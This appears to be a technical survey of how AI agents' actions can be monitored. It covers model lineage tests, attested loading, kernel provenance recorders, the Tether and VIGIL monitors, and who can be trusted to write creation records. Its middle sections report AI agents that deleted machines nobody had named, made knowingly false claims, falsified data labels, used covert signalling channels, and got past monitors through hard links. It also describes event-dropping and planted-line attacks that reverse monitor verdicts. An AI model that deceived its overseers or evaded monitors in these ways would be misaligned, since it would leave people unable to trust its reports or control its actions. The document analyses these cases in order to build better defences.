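The p-values are exact if the training procedure treats all hidden units alike, which standard methods do. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and correctly classified every one, including the 69 that shared an origin. For the related pairs they list, the p-values were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The test also identified a descendant of Llama 2 after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different starting weights, and the test correctly found no evidence of a link.

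A more general version compares the units' activity on sample text instead of their row numbers and works across architectures. Its output isn't a guaranteed p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs. It can also find partial copies. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used to initialize layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A registration rule therefore must specify whether a model that contains part of M counts as a copy.

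Other tests calibrate against unrelated models, so the number of these models limits how strong the evidence can be. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares the similarity of two models with the scores of n independent models and reports a relation if the similarity exceeds all n scores. The p-value bound is then 1/(n + 1), so a bound of 1% requires 99 independent models. Ten fine-tuned versions of one model don't count as ten independent models, because they share an origin.

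These scores are also symmetric, so they don't show which of two related models is the parent, or whether the two are siblings instead. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests for direct descent and finds that similarity-based methods often misidentify other members of the same family as the parent. Its own method had an AUC of 0.977 on Llama 3 models, meaning that a true parent–child pair scored higher than a false one about 98% of the time.

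Some tools still handle quantised files poorly. *modelDNA* (2026) evaluates a test on 15 models from six families, with parentage taken from the publishers' documentation, and on 107 pairs of unrelated models. It leaves quantised copies out of the score because the tool is supposed to abstain on them. Abstaining is sensible if a false accusation would do serious harm, but it means the tool can't settle how the registration rule applies to the 35 GB file.

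### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A poorly chosen statistic can make unrelated models look like copies. At the end of 2025, the South Korean company Upstage released Solar Open 100B under a government programme for domestically developed models. Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) recounts how the head of another company, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of values inside a model. He expected about 0.38 for independent models.

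Upstage replied that unrelated models also reach a cosine similarity of about 99%, because LayerNorm weights start near 1 and stay there. A calculation supports this. If two lists of numbers vary independently around an average of 1 with standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.990 for s = 0.1. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University recommended the Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average first, and that correlation was close to zero.

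Zhu and colleagues use permutation tests to guard against this mistake. They shuffle the hidden units of one model many times and check whether the real order gives a higher similarity than the shuffled orders. If every value is close to 1, shuffling hardly changes the cosine similarity, so a score of 0.989 is no evidence of copying.

Upstage also published checkpoints and the record of its training run, including how the error fell from the start. Unlike a comparison of finished weights, this evidence documents how the model was made, though its value depends on whether the record is genuine.

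### Tests that use only a model's answers

If a suspected copy runs behind an online service, an auditor may be able to send it questions but not inspect its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They send the same random prompts to the suspected child, the possible parent and a set of control models, and compare the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which two models produce the same token:

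```
μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / (number of prompts)
```

The test reports descent only if the child agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control model, after a correction for multiple comparisons. On two collections totaling over 600 models, using 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the reported links were real (precision), and the test found 80–90% of the real links (recall). At that rate, a registry would miss one or two of every ten derived models. Most models in the larger collection were derived from other models, so precision could be lower in a search where derived models are rare.

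Extra prompts helped the test find more real links but lowered its precision, because it also began to detect resemblances unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls from the larger and more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real. Two medical models may often agree because they do the same job, and general-purpose controls don't reveal this.

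Comparing models' behaviour can also fail to show whether one descends from another. Zhu and colleagues compared the output probabilities of Llama 2 with those of other models. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than the first Llama did, even though the first Llama was trained independently. The same weights can also produce quite different answers under different system prompts. *Stemma* (2026) therefore separates the underlying model from its deployment configuration, and counts two running models as related if their underlying models are identical or one was derived from the other.

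An owner who kept the training records can get stronger evidence from answers. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates the probability that the suspected model assigns to each of the original's training examples, and correlates this with the order in which the original was trained on them. If the owner shuffled the examples at random, an independent model should not show this correlation. The test gave p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. Its null hypothesis is that the suspected model is independent of the whole training run, so a model distilled from the original isn't strictly independent, although Zhu and colleagues would class it as independent.

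Owners can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give unusual, preset replies to certain queries. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that uses eight secret queries and identifies the model if at least one returns the preset reply. In the tests in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted fingerprints remained effective after quantisation, and most survived fine-tuning on two ordinary datasets. This method is useful for the 35 GB file, but it works only if the owner planted a fingerprint before release.

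If the rule covers student models, it needs a separate test for distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes one that requires the student's weights but not the teacher's, and can identify the likely teacher among several candidates. Its classification experiments used image models, so they provide little evidence about whether the test would recognise a distilled language model.

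### Attested loading

Hashes identify a file, but the registration rule concerns what a process has loaded. Attested loading connects the two with a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system, including its operator. The hardware can produce a signed report, an attestation, about the software running there. A design such as the one in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) can supply the event loaded(p,w) as follows:

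1. The hardware measures the software at start-up by hashing it.
2. That software hashes the model's weights once, before it answers any requests.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the software returns the weights' digest and that number, signed with a key held inside the environment.
4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the hardware manufacturer, that the software is the expected version, and that the digest belongs to M.
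5. Further signatures can link each answer to the same digest, so the verifier knows which model produced it.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the graphics processor's own report on NVIDIA's Hopper chips confirms that the chip is genuine and in confidential mode. The verifier can't learn anything about the weights from that report alone. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer NVIDIA systems that combine this report with one from the main processor about the software, but that software still has to hash the weights.

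The slowdown is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The main limits come from what the verifier has to trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the hardware design, the manufacturer's attestation service and an up-to-date list of expected measurements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that, at the time, NVIDIA did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering.

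Attestation uses the same-bytes criterion, so the verifier needs a digest for every conversion, quantisation and fine-tuned version that counts as M. The 140 GB version of M doesn't fit on a chip with 80 GB of memory, so one running copy may produce reports from two or more chips. The registry should group these reports under one copy so that it doesn't count a single deployment several times.

### What a positive lineage test leaves open

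A test that uses only the weights can show that a file on a company server descends from M, but it can't determine who made the copy, when they made it or how many processes are running it. Agent a may have made the file on Monday and started one process with it, or a colleague may have made it on Friday and started ten. The weights are identical in both cases, so the test gives the same result. A test that uses a model's answers has the same limit, since ten processes with the same weights and settings can all give the answers that one would.

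If P1 and P3 apply to weights instead of machines, a positive lineage test establishes neither the creator P1 requires nor the count P3 requires. An owner who gives each recipient a differently marked version can use the planted fingerprints to narrow down the source of a leak, but they identify the version that leaked, not the person who copied it.

The missing facts have to come from records made at the time. A storage service can log each read of M's weights with the agent's origin label, and the digest of every large file written. If read(a,f) and wrote(a,g) carry the same digest, the monitor can recognise an exact copy and attribute it to a. Recognising a converted copy requires a record from the conversion program, and a transfer through an unrecorded channel leaves no event. To count running copies, the company also needs a loading record from every machine that could run M, because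 an attestation from one machine doesn't rule out a copy on another. Checking a rule such as "delete M by Friday" requires the same coverage if the rule means every copy rather than some copy.

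## Actions and channels that the trace does not record

If someone copies M's weights through an unlogged channel, the trace contains no event for the copy, and the monitor treats the trace as if nobody had made a copy. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, which is the assumption that anything missing from the record did not happen.

The assumption matters most for bans. Suppose agent a must not use the network during a task:

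```
ALWAYS ∀h. ¬connected(a,h)
```

The event connected(a,h) records that agent a opened a connection to host h. A trace with no such event satisfies the rule, whether the agent stayed offline or connected in a way that the trace did not record. A reported connection is real, but a clean result shows that the agent stayed offline only if the trace records every connection.

### VIGIL and the network ban

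*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. VIGIL monitors agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a certain kind of work. It checks the agent's tool calls against rules in the skill's documents, such as "validate a file before another step uses it".

An agent can read a file through a shell command, a dedicated tool call or one field of a larger request. VIGIL translates all of these into the same kind of typed event, which records the action, its arguments by name, its status (success or error) and a shortened version of its output. It then turns the events and their order into a set of facts that it treats as complete. In one example, an agent that processes dashcam video makes no network call, so the facts contain none and VIGIL counts a ban on network access as satisfied.

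The step from "no network event" to "no network access" is sound under four conditions:

- Every way of reaching the network passes through a point that records it (complete mediation).
- The translation recognises each of these records as a network event.
- No record disappears on its way to the monitor.
- Recording covers the whole run, including programs that keep running after the command that started them.

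VIGIL records tool calls. Li and colleagues assume that the collector is complete, and they state that VIGIL does not observe computation inside an opaque script. The command name `curl` reveals network access, but `python build.py` shows only that Python ran a script. VIGIL can recover some arguments by analysing the source code of scripts that come with a skill, but this doesn't cover everything a script may do.

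In testing, VIGIL missed a violation of a rule that required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. Both actions took place inside the script, so the trace contained neither.

VIGIL found 69 of 72 violations in 152 labelled runs and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to evidence hidden inside scripts. The true miss rate could be higher, because people labelled the runs by inspecting recordings and could also have missed actions that left no sign there.

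### Lampson's confinement problem

Even a complete record of actions does not reveal every way in which information can leave. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to confine a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places that the confined program can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
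- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services.
- Covert channels are mechanisms that nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared processor.

The coding agent has a legitimate channel of this kind. P3 allows it up to three machines at once, and the cloud provider's invoice shows how many it used. The agent can pass two bits of information to anyone who reads the invoice by starting zero, one, two or three machines, while complying with P1 to P4. The log contains every creation and deletion, but nothing in it shows that the number of machines was a message.

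Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but surprisingly large, and that a designer had to list them all and block each one. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He added that there is generally no sign when a program leaks a customer's confidential data.

A log may also leave out messages between agents, in which case a monitor has no basis for connecting one agent's actions with another's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated over an unsanctioned board in July.

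### Why one run cannot show that no information flowed

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that nothing about a secret file f reaches outsiders. The usual formal version of this guarantee is noninterference:

```
for all possible runs r and s of the agent:
    if r and s have the same inputs except for the contents of f,
    then outsiders receive the same messages in r and s
```

P1 to P4 each hold or fail for a single run, whereas noninterference compares pairs of runs. In the following example, f records whether the company will buy a competitor, and each agent reads f and then sends a status message to an outside contractor.

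| | Run 1: f contains "yes" | Run 2: f contains "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | sends "done" | sends "done" |
| Agent B | sends "done" | sends "finished" |

Agent A reveals nothing about f, but a contractor who knows how agent B works can tell from B's message what f contains. The two agents produce the same trace in run 1, so no monitor that reads only this trace can correctly judge whether each agent reveals f's contents. More detailed logging of their actions doesn't help, because both agents do the same things in run 1 and differ only in what they would have done if f had contained something else.

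Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which is a condition on sets of runs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the guarantees that its monitor cannot give exactly, because the monitor reads one run at a time.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule on each run, such as "after reading f, send nothing outside the company". If the agent obeys this rule in every run, the contents of f cannot affect its external messages, because it sends them all before it reads f. But the rule also stops agent A, which is harmless.

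More selective tracking can miss leaks. Suppose a tracker marks a file as secret only when a program that has read the secret file f writes to it. One program reads f and creates an empty file called `flag` only if f contains "yes". A second program then tells an outsider whether `flag` exists. If f contains "yes", the tracker marks `flag` and can block the message. If f contains "no", the first program writes nothing, so the tracker marks nothing and the message gets through. The outsider learns from the absence of `flag` that f does not contain "yes".

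In a test environment, an operator can run the agent with different versions of f and compare the messages. This can reveal that the messages depend on f, but it cannot rule out a dependence for versions that nobody tried. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to f. The operator therefore has to run the agent many times with each version and compare how often each message occurs.

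### Recording in the operating system

VIGIL missed the archive script because it observes only tool calls. But to write or delete a file, a script has to make a system call, a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. A recorder in the kernel can therefore observe file and network operations by any program on the machine, including programs the agent writes.

Such a recorder uses hooks, which are places in the kernel's code where the kernel runs an extra function. Linux has hooks at the start and end of system calls, and a separate set for Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework for access control. The kernel runs an LSM hook when it creates an internal object, such as an inode, or before it gives a program access to one, and the function at the hook can refuse the access. Developers now often attach functions with eBPF, which loads small programs into a running kernel after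 checking that they terminate and use memory safely.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain et al., 2026) explains why the position of a logging hook matters. When a system call starts, the file name is still in the calling program's memory. If an attacker changes the name after the hook logs it but before the kernel uses it, the log contains a harmless name while the kernel opens a different file. In Linux 6.14, 282 of 407 system calls take at least one argument that points into the program's memory. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks resist this attack better because they run after the kernel has copied the arguments.

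A recorder at the start of a system call also logs requests that the kernel then refuses. A monitor could count a refused deletion as a real one and wrongly report a violation of P1. To prevent this, the recorder can also log the result of each call, or it can run after all the other LSM functions have allowed the access.

### How CamFlow and CamQuery argue for completeness

CamFlow, described in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer et al., 2017), records the provenance of a whole Linux system from start-up to shutdown. It builds a graph whose nodes include processes, files and network packets, and whose edges show how information moves between them. It uses LSM hooks for most events, but LSM has no suitable hook for outgoing packets, so CamFlow records those through NetFilter, the kernel's system for filtering network traffic.

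CamQuery extends CamFlow with rules that run inside the kernel before an action takes effect, so they can prevent the action. Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, argue in several steps that its record is complete:

1. Earlier formal work on where the kernel runs LSM hooks supports the claim that they mediate access to kernel objects.
2. Access control and information flow are different matters, so this does not yet show that the hooks cover every flow.
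3. Georget and colleagues analysed the kernel's source code and found that a small number of additional hooks would be enough to intercept all flows between kernel objects.
4. CamFlow's developers maintain a patch that adds hooks on the basis of this work.

They also check accuracy by automatically deriving from the source code what graph each hook should produce, and then inspecting the results by hand.

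This argument is much stronger than assuming that the collector is complete, but it depends on the patch. Houssel and colleagues regard the completeness of LSM hooks as an open question. They report that Georget's group found missing hooks in Linux 4.3, including some for pipes and shared memory, and that the standard kernel has since gained only some of them. The argument also covers only flows between kernel objects and assumes a trustworthy kernel. CamQuery's example rule against leaks does not cover side channels.

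Shared memory is difficult for any recorder of this kind because once two processes share a region, they can read and write it without further system calls, so no hook runs. CamFlow therefore assumes that whenever information enters or leaves a process, it also moves to or from the shared region. As a result, the graph includes the real flows and some that never happened.

The coding agent's machines run at a cloud provider. The kernel on the agent's computer can record a connection to the provider, but if the connection is encrypted, the recording cannot show whether a request created a machine or deleted one. P1 to P3 therefore still need the provider's log.

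### Lost records

Even a complete set of hooks can produce an incomplete log. The hooks write records into a buffer, and a separate program empties it. If records arrive faster than this program can process them, the buffer fills and the system drops some.

Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, tested an attack that exploits this. They ran Sysdig, a widely used recorder, on Linux with its default scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. While one program made a very large number of system calls, which any ordinary user can do, other programs packed a secret folder into an archive, uploaded it and replaced a harmless script with a malicious one. Sysdig lost nearly all events during these steps, and the graph reconstructed from its log showed none of the steps. An agent could probably cause similar losses by accident, for example with a large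 file search.

Venus, a scheduler designed to keep the recorder from losing events, uses reinforcement learning to decide how much processor time the recorder needs. It prevented all observed losses in settings where other schedulers lost 39% to 98% of events. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not formally guarantee completeness.

Houssel and colleagues measured both overhead and losses for several recorders. Their tests made 50,000 network connections, wrote 50,000 files and started 50,000 processes, so they knew how many events to expect:

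```
log loss = 1 − (events recorded / events expected)
```

| Recorder | Added processor time | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 5.9% (network), 12% (files) | none |
| CamFlow | 55% (network), 45% (files) | 95–96% in two tests, none in the process test |
| SPADE | 13.4% (processes) | 91–99% |

CamFlow can therefore have a hook for every flow and still lose most of the records under heavy load. CamFlow's developers had reported much lower overheads for CamQuery's capture system: 2% for compiling the Linux kernel and 14% for a demanding file benchmark. These figures come from different workloads, hardware and software versions, so they do not contradict the later results. Houssel and colleagues note that eAudit was the only provenance system in their survey whose evaluation had considered lost records.

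eAudit avoids losses partly because it writes out a plain stream of system calls and does not build a graph. That suits a first-order monitor, which reads a sequence of events anyway. Rules that follow chains of causes still need a graph, but another program can build it later from the stream.

Recording only the agent's container reduces overhead and stops activity in other containers from filling the buffer, though the agent's own activity can still fill it. Houssel and colleagues attached an eBPF program to a single container through LSM hooks and measured overheads of 0.45% for starting processes, 0.69% for network connections and 7.89% for creating files. Each test recorded only one type of event, so a full set of hooks would add more overhead.

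Every recorder should number its records or count the ones it drops, so that the monitor can distinguish a gap from a quiet period. If the log has a gap, the monitor should not report that the network ban was satisfied. A stricter policy is to refuse any action that the system cannot record. Pasquier and colleagues mention that earlier provenance monitors did this when, for example, they ran out of memory. Refusal keeps the log complete but can interrupt legitimate work on a busy machine.

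### Tether's result and its condition

Tether records system calls specifically for agents that work in a terminal. It handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a temporary sandbox that keeps file changes separate from the real system.
2. It traces the command's system calls and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy, an intermediary that can inspect them.
3. It translates the trace into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying a file or uploading one.
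4. It checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, it applies the file changes and forwards the requests; otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload with an identical command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. A monitor that checked only the command's text could not distinguish the two uploads.

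Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of Linux and software engineering tasks, in which some agents also pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 199 harmful runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and all 145 from LinuxArena. It raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs, respectively. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6% of the same harmful runs in its default configuration and raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless ones.

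Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Tether could capture it and describe it with one of its abstract actions. This selection favours Tether in the comparison with Auto Mode, because it excludes runs that Tether cannot fully trace but that a language model might still judge correctly.

Sistla and colleagues also examined other runs that they could replay. They classed 28.2% of runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% from LinuxArena as requiring a person or language model to understand the content. For example, when an agent puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, the file operations are the same as for good code. In a further 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively, Tether could detect a background process or database operation and block it or ask the user, but could not trace what happened inside it.

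Blocking what the system cannot trace is a sensible way to make the closed-world assumption true. Tether's tracing stops when the foreground command ends, so a policy can forbid background processes. It also blocks `io_uring`, a Linux interface that moves data without the usual read and write calls. But the agent then cannot do legitimate work that depends on these features, such as running the database that many software projects need.

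The tracer can also have gaps. When Sistla and colleagues told another agent to get past Tether, the agent initially succeeded in 40% of attempts. The gaps included hard links, which the tracer had not handled. After they fixed these gaps, the success rate fell to 0%. The test covered ten tasks and only actions within Tether's scope, so it gives no evidence about other channels.

### Dependency explosion

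Recorders designed to capture every flow tend to report some that did not happen. If a process reads one file and then writes another, CamFlow and Tether may link the two even if the process used nothing from the first file. In a long-running program, these false links cause the same dependency explosion as in a shared service.

Language models are an extreme case, because anything in a model's context, the text it has received so far, may influence what it writes next. Tether represents this with a context label T. When the agent reads or writes a resource r, the labels change as follows, where ⊔ selects the stricter of two confidentiality labels:

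```
read(r):    T := T ⊔ label(r)
write(r):   label(r) := label(r) ⊔ T
```

T can only become stricter during a run. Once the agent reads one sensitive file, everything it writes from its context for the rest of the run counts as at least sensitive. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from reads of sensitive or secret files. A typical cause was a search of the whole disk, which opened these files whether or not the agent used their contents.

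If the tracker keeps individual links instead of one label, the number of links grows quickly. An agent that reads 200 files and then creates ten machines produces 2,000 links, although a single configuration file may have determined all ten machines. To find out whether a particular file mattered, an investigator would have to determine what the agent would have done without it. Noninterference requires the same comparison between runs, but the log contains only one run.

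Several methods reduce the number of links. When a command copies a file directly, Tether passes the label from the old file to the new one without changing T, because the contents never enter the model's context. For ordinary programs, Pasquier and colleagues cite BEEP, which divides a program's execution into smaller units and links each output only to the inputs of its own unit. A language model's context has no such units, but an operator can approximate them by giving each subtask to a subagent with a fresh context and only the files it needs. The subagent's answer still carries the labels of those files back to the main agent.

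P1 to P3 depend only on which agent led to a machine, not on which file did, so 2,000 links within one agent's context don't affect them. Messages between agents are harder to handle. If agent b sends agent a one message and a then creates ten machines, a cautious dependency graph such as FORGE's marks both agents as causes. P3 then counts the machines against b, and P1 allows b to delete them. An origin label that follows only the chain of requests from a's task avoids this, but it also leaves b out when b's message persuaded a to create the machines.

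## Who writes the creation record, and whether it can be trusted

P1, origin labels and dependency graphs all rely on a record of who created what. A false record can excuse a violation, so it matters who writes it. The record has to come from a source that has accurate information about what happened, and the agent must not be able to change what that source records.

Four parties could write the creation record: the agent, its runtime, the service that creates the object, or a broker between the runtime and the service. The runtime is the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and returns the results.

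| Author | What it can know | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | which task an action was for, and which changes it meant to make | it can forget, mistake a user's work for its own, or report work it didn't do |
| Runtime | the session, and each tool call with its arguments and result | it can misclassify a call, accept planted text as fact, or miss what a script does |
| Service | the object's permanent ID, its creation time and the credential behind the request | it can name a shared account or a borrowed credential instead of the agent |
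| Broker | the agent's identity, its request and the object that came back | it misses requests that bypass it and repeats the provider's errors |

When one commit leads to ten new machines, the agent can record that it made the commit but may never receive the machines' IDs. The cloud provider has the IDs but records the template service as the caller. A broker in front of the template service can link the machines to the agent, provided the request still carries the agent's origin label.

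### The agent's own account

An agent needs a record of its own work whenever a user asks it to undo its changes. If the user has been editing the same files, the agent must identify its own edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the agent, after a long run, has to revert its own operations while leaving a simulated user's work intact. This combines P1 and P2 for edits, since the agent should undo only its own changes and all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a newer model to the comparison.

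| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on avoidance and very badly on reversion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training that rewarded the model for not reverting a simulated user's conflicting edits. A model can earn that reward by leaving unfamiliar edits alone. To revert its own work, it also has to tell its edits from the user's, and OpenAI trained later agents on that task directly.

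GPT-5.5 improves on GPT-5.4 mostly by undoing its own changes more completely. Among runs that preserved the user's work, GPT-5.4 reverted perfectly in about a third and GPT-5.5 in about nine tenths, assuming the scores are shares of runs and every perfect reversion also preserves that work. GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of runs. The runs were deliberately difficult, so everyday failure rates are probably lower, but a monitor shouldn't rely on a creation record of this quality.

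For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports how well models complete tasks without overwriting data that the testers placed in their way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoidance and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, and both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and similar resources. GPT-6 Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates were 0.0% when the model had a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval. The results suggest that newer models choose their targets more carefully, but the results aren't comparable with the reversion scores.

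Mistakes about targets also occur in real use. In the case from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol cleaned up three virtual machines that the user had not named. It also forcibly removed worktrees, which are separate working copies of a code repository. It accurately acknowledged the possible loss of work, but too late to protect that work, and it stopped after the user objected. If the agent had been responsible for recording which machines the user had authorised it to delete, it might have entered the machines it had substituted.

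Some false accounts are deliberate. In another case from the same monitoring, GPT-5.6 Sol knowingly made a false claim when it changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI also measured false statements in final reports on coding tasks, including false claims of completed actions. On tasks chosen to provoke such statements, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

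Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a larger difference in a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a human asked about them. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rate strong evidence of good behaviour, because the testing period was short and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

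Long-running agents must also track which permissions belong to which task. OpenAI gave Astra an initial task, several related tasks and then a final one, all in the same environment, and often changed the agent's permissions without saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. An agent that confuses the limits of its tasks may also record a machine under the wrong task.

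An agent's statements can still be useful if the monitor treats them differently for each rule. A false claim to have created a colleague's machine m9 hides a violation of P1, but it can only cause false alarms under P2 and P3. The monitor can therefore use the claim to require that the agent delete m9 before the task ends, but not as permission for the deletion. It still needs another source of information about machines that the agent created but did not mention.

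### Generic rules on recorded tool calls

The runtime has an advantage over the agent in writing the record because it can log each call and result without relying on the model's description. Kekatos and colleagues tested in detail what a monitor can conclude from such records by replaying runs from three collections.

- From AgentDojo they used runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without any defence. These comprised 6,680 runs with a planted instruction and 123 benign runs. AgentDojo's own labels show that 1,931 of the attacks succeeded.
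- From STAC they used all 483 attack chains, including the harmful last step that the benchmark stores separately. STAC has no benign runs.
- From R-Judge they used 301 records labelled unsafe and 270 labelled safe.

MonPoly needs events of fixed types, but each benchmark has its own tools, so a program called a canonicaliser translated tool calls into standard events by looking for keywords in the tools' names. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then calls `delete`. The canonicaliser dropped the first two calls and turned the last two into an approval and a destructive action.

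Kekatos and colleagues wrote five generic rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. The search formula for the first has the same form as P1's:

```
destructive(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)
```

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
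| AgentDojo | 70.1% of successful attacks | 29.3% |
| STAC | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first report came early enough to prevent the final harmful call. The result on R-Judge was low because most of its unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or private information, which a rule about types of action cannot detect.

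The errors came from the input, not the monitor. Three other monitors, including DejaVu and a formally verified version of MonPoly, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. AgentDojo's runs contained no approvals, so the generic rules flagged every risky type of action, as a list of forbidden keywords would. Kekatos and colleagues consider them suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

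The canonicaliser also made mistakes. On 54 tools that the researchers had classified by hand, it chose exactly the right class for 47. Its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.84, so about one in ten of the classes it assigned was wrong and it missed about one in six of the correct ones. It recognised all seven destructive tools but wrongly classified two others as destructive, and it recognised only four of the six tools that send data out. For P4, missing a tool that sends data out would leave the monitor without a sent event to check.

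With other reasonable ways of classifying the tools, between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful AgentDojo attacks were flagged, along with between 26.0% and 43.9% of benign runs. An operator can avoid most of this uncertainty by having each tool's developer declare what the tool does, instead of guessing from its name.

### Known payees and one planted line

The known-payee rule, which accepts a transfer if the payee already appears in the account records, reduced false alarms because it uses the history of a value. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two banking runs that contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. The origin of the account number distinguishes the runs, which the last call alone doesn't. In the legitimate run, the lookup returned the account that receives the money, while in the attacked run that account appears only in the text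 of an email.

They applied a similar rule to email, accepting a recipient who had already appeared in a contact, participant or sender field. The rule reduced the share of 46 benign GPT-4o runs with alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 42.5% to 39.2%. Across 1,376 benign runs from many models, it removed 37 alarms and added none.

In both rules, an earlier appearance of the value serves the same purpose as the creation event in P1, so a false appearance can excuse a violation. The canonicaliser counted a payee as known if an account number followed a label such as "recipient:" or "sender:" in an earlier message. Anyone who could get text into a message could therefore write the record. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding a single line with the attacker's account or address to each successful attack that the rules had flagged.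 They tried four forms of this line.

| Form of the planted line | Payee verdicts reversed (403 runs) | Email verdicts reversed (203 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| directory-style entry | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| quoted or forwarded entry | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| mention in ordinary text | 0% | 0% |
| identifier in another format | 0% | 0% |

The attack doesn't have to deceive the language model a second time. It only has to match the pattern that the canonicaliser looks for.

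An obvious repair is to accept values only from tool results and not from other messages. This doesn't help, because a planted line can itself arrive as a tool result. The email rule already had this restriction, and the planted line still reversed 99.0% of its verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues instead tied each value to a lookup that the agent had issued:

```
known(p)  :=  ∃t. ONCE (lookup(t) ∧ NEXT result(t,p))
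```

Here t identifies the lookup, and NEXT φ requires φ to hold at the next position in the trace. A payee counts as known only if it occurs in the answer to such a lookup. The planted lines were not part of the answer to any lookup, so the share of reversed verdicts fell to 0% for all four forms. On the original runs, both rules flagged exactly as many attacks and benign runs as before.

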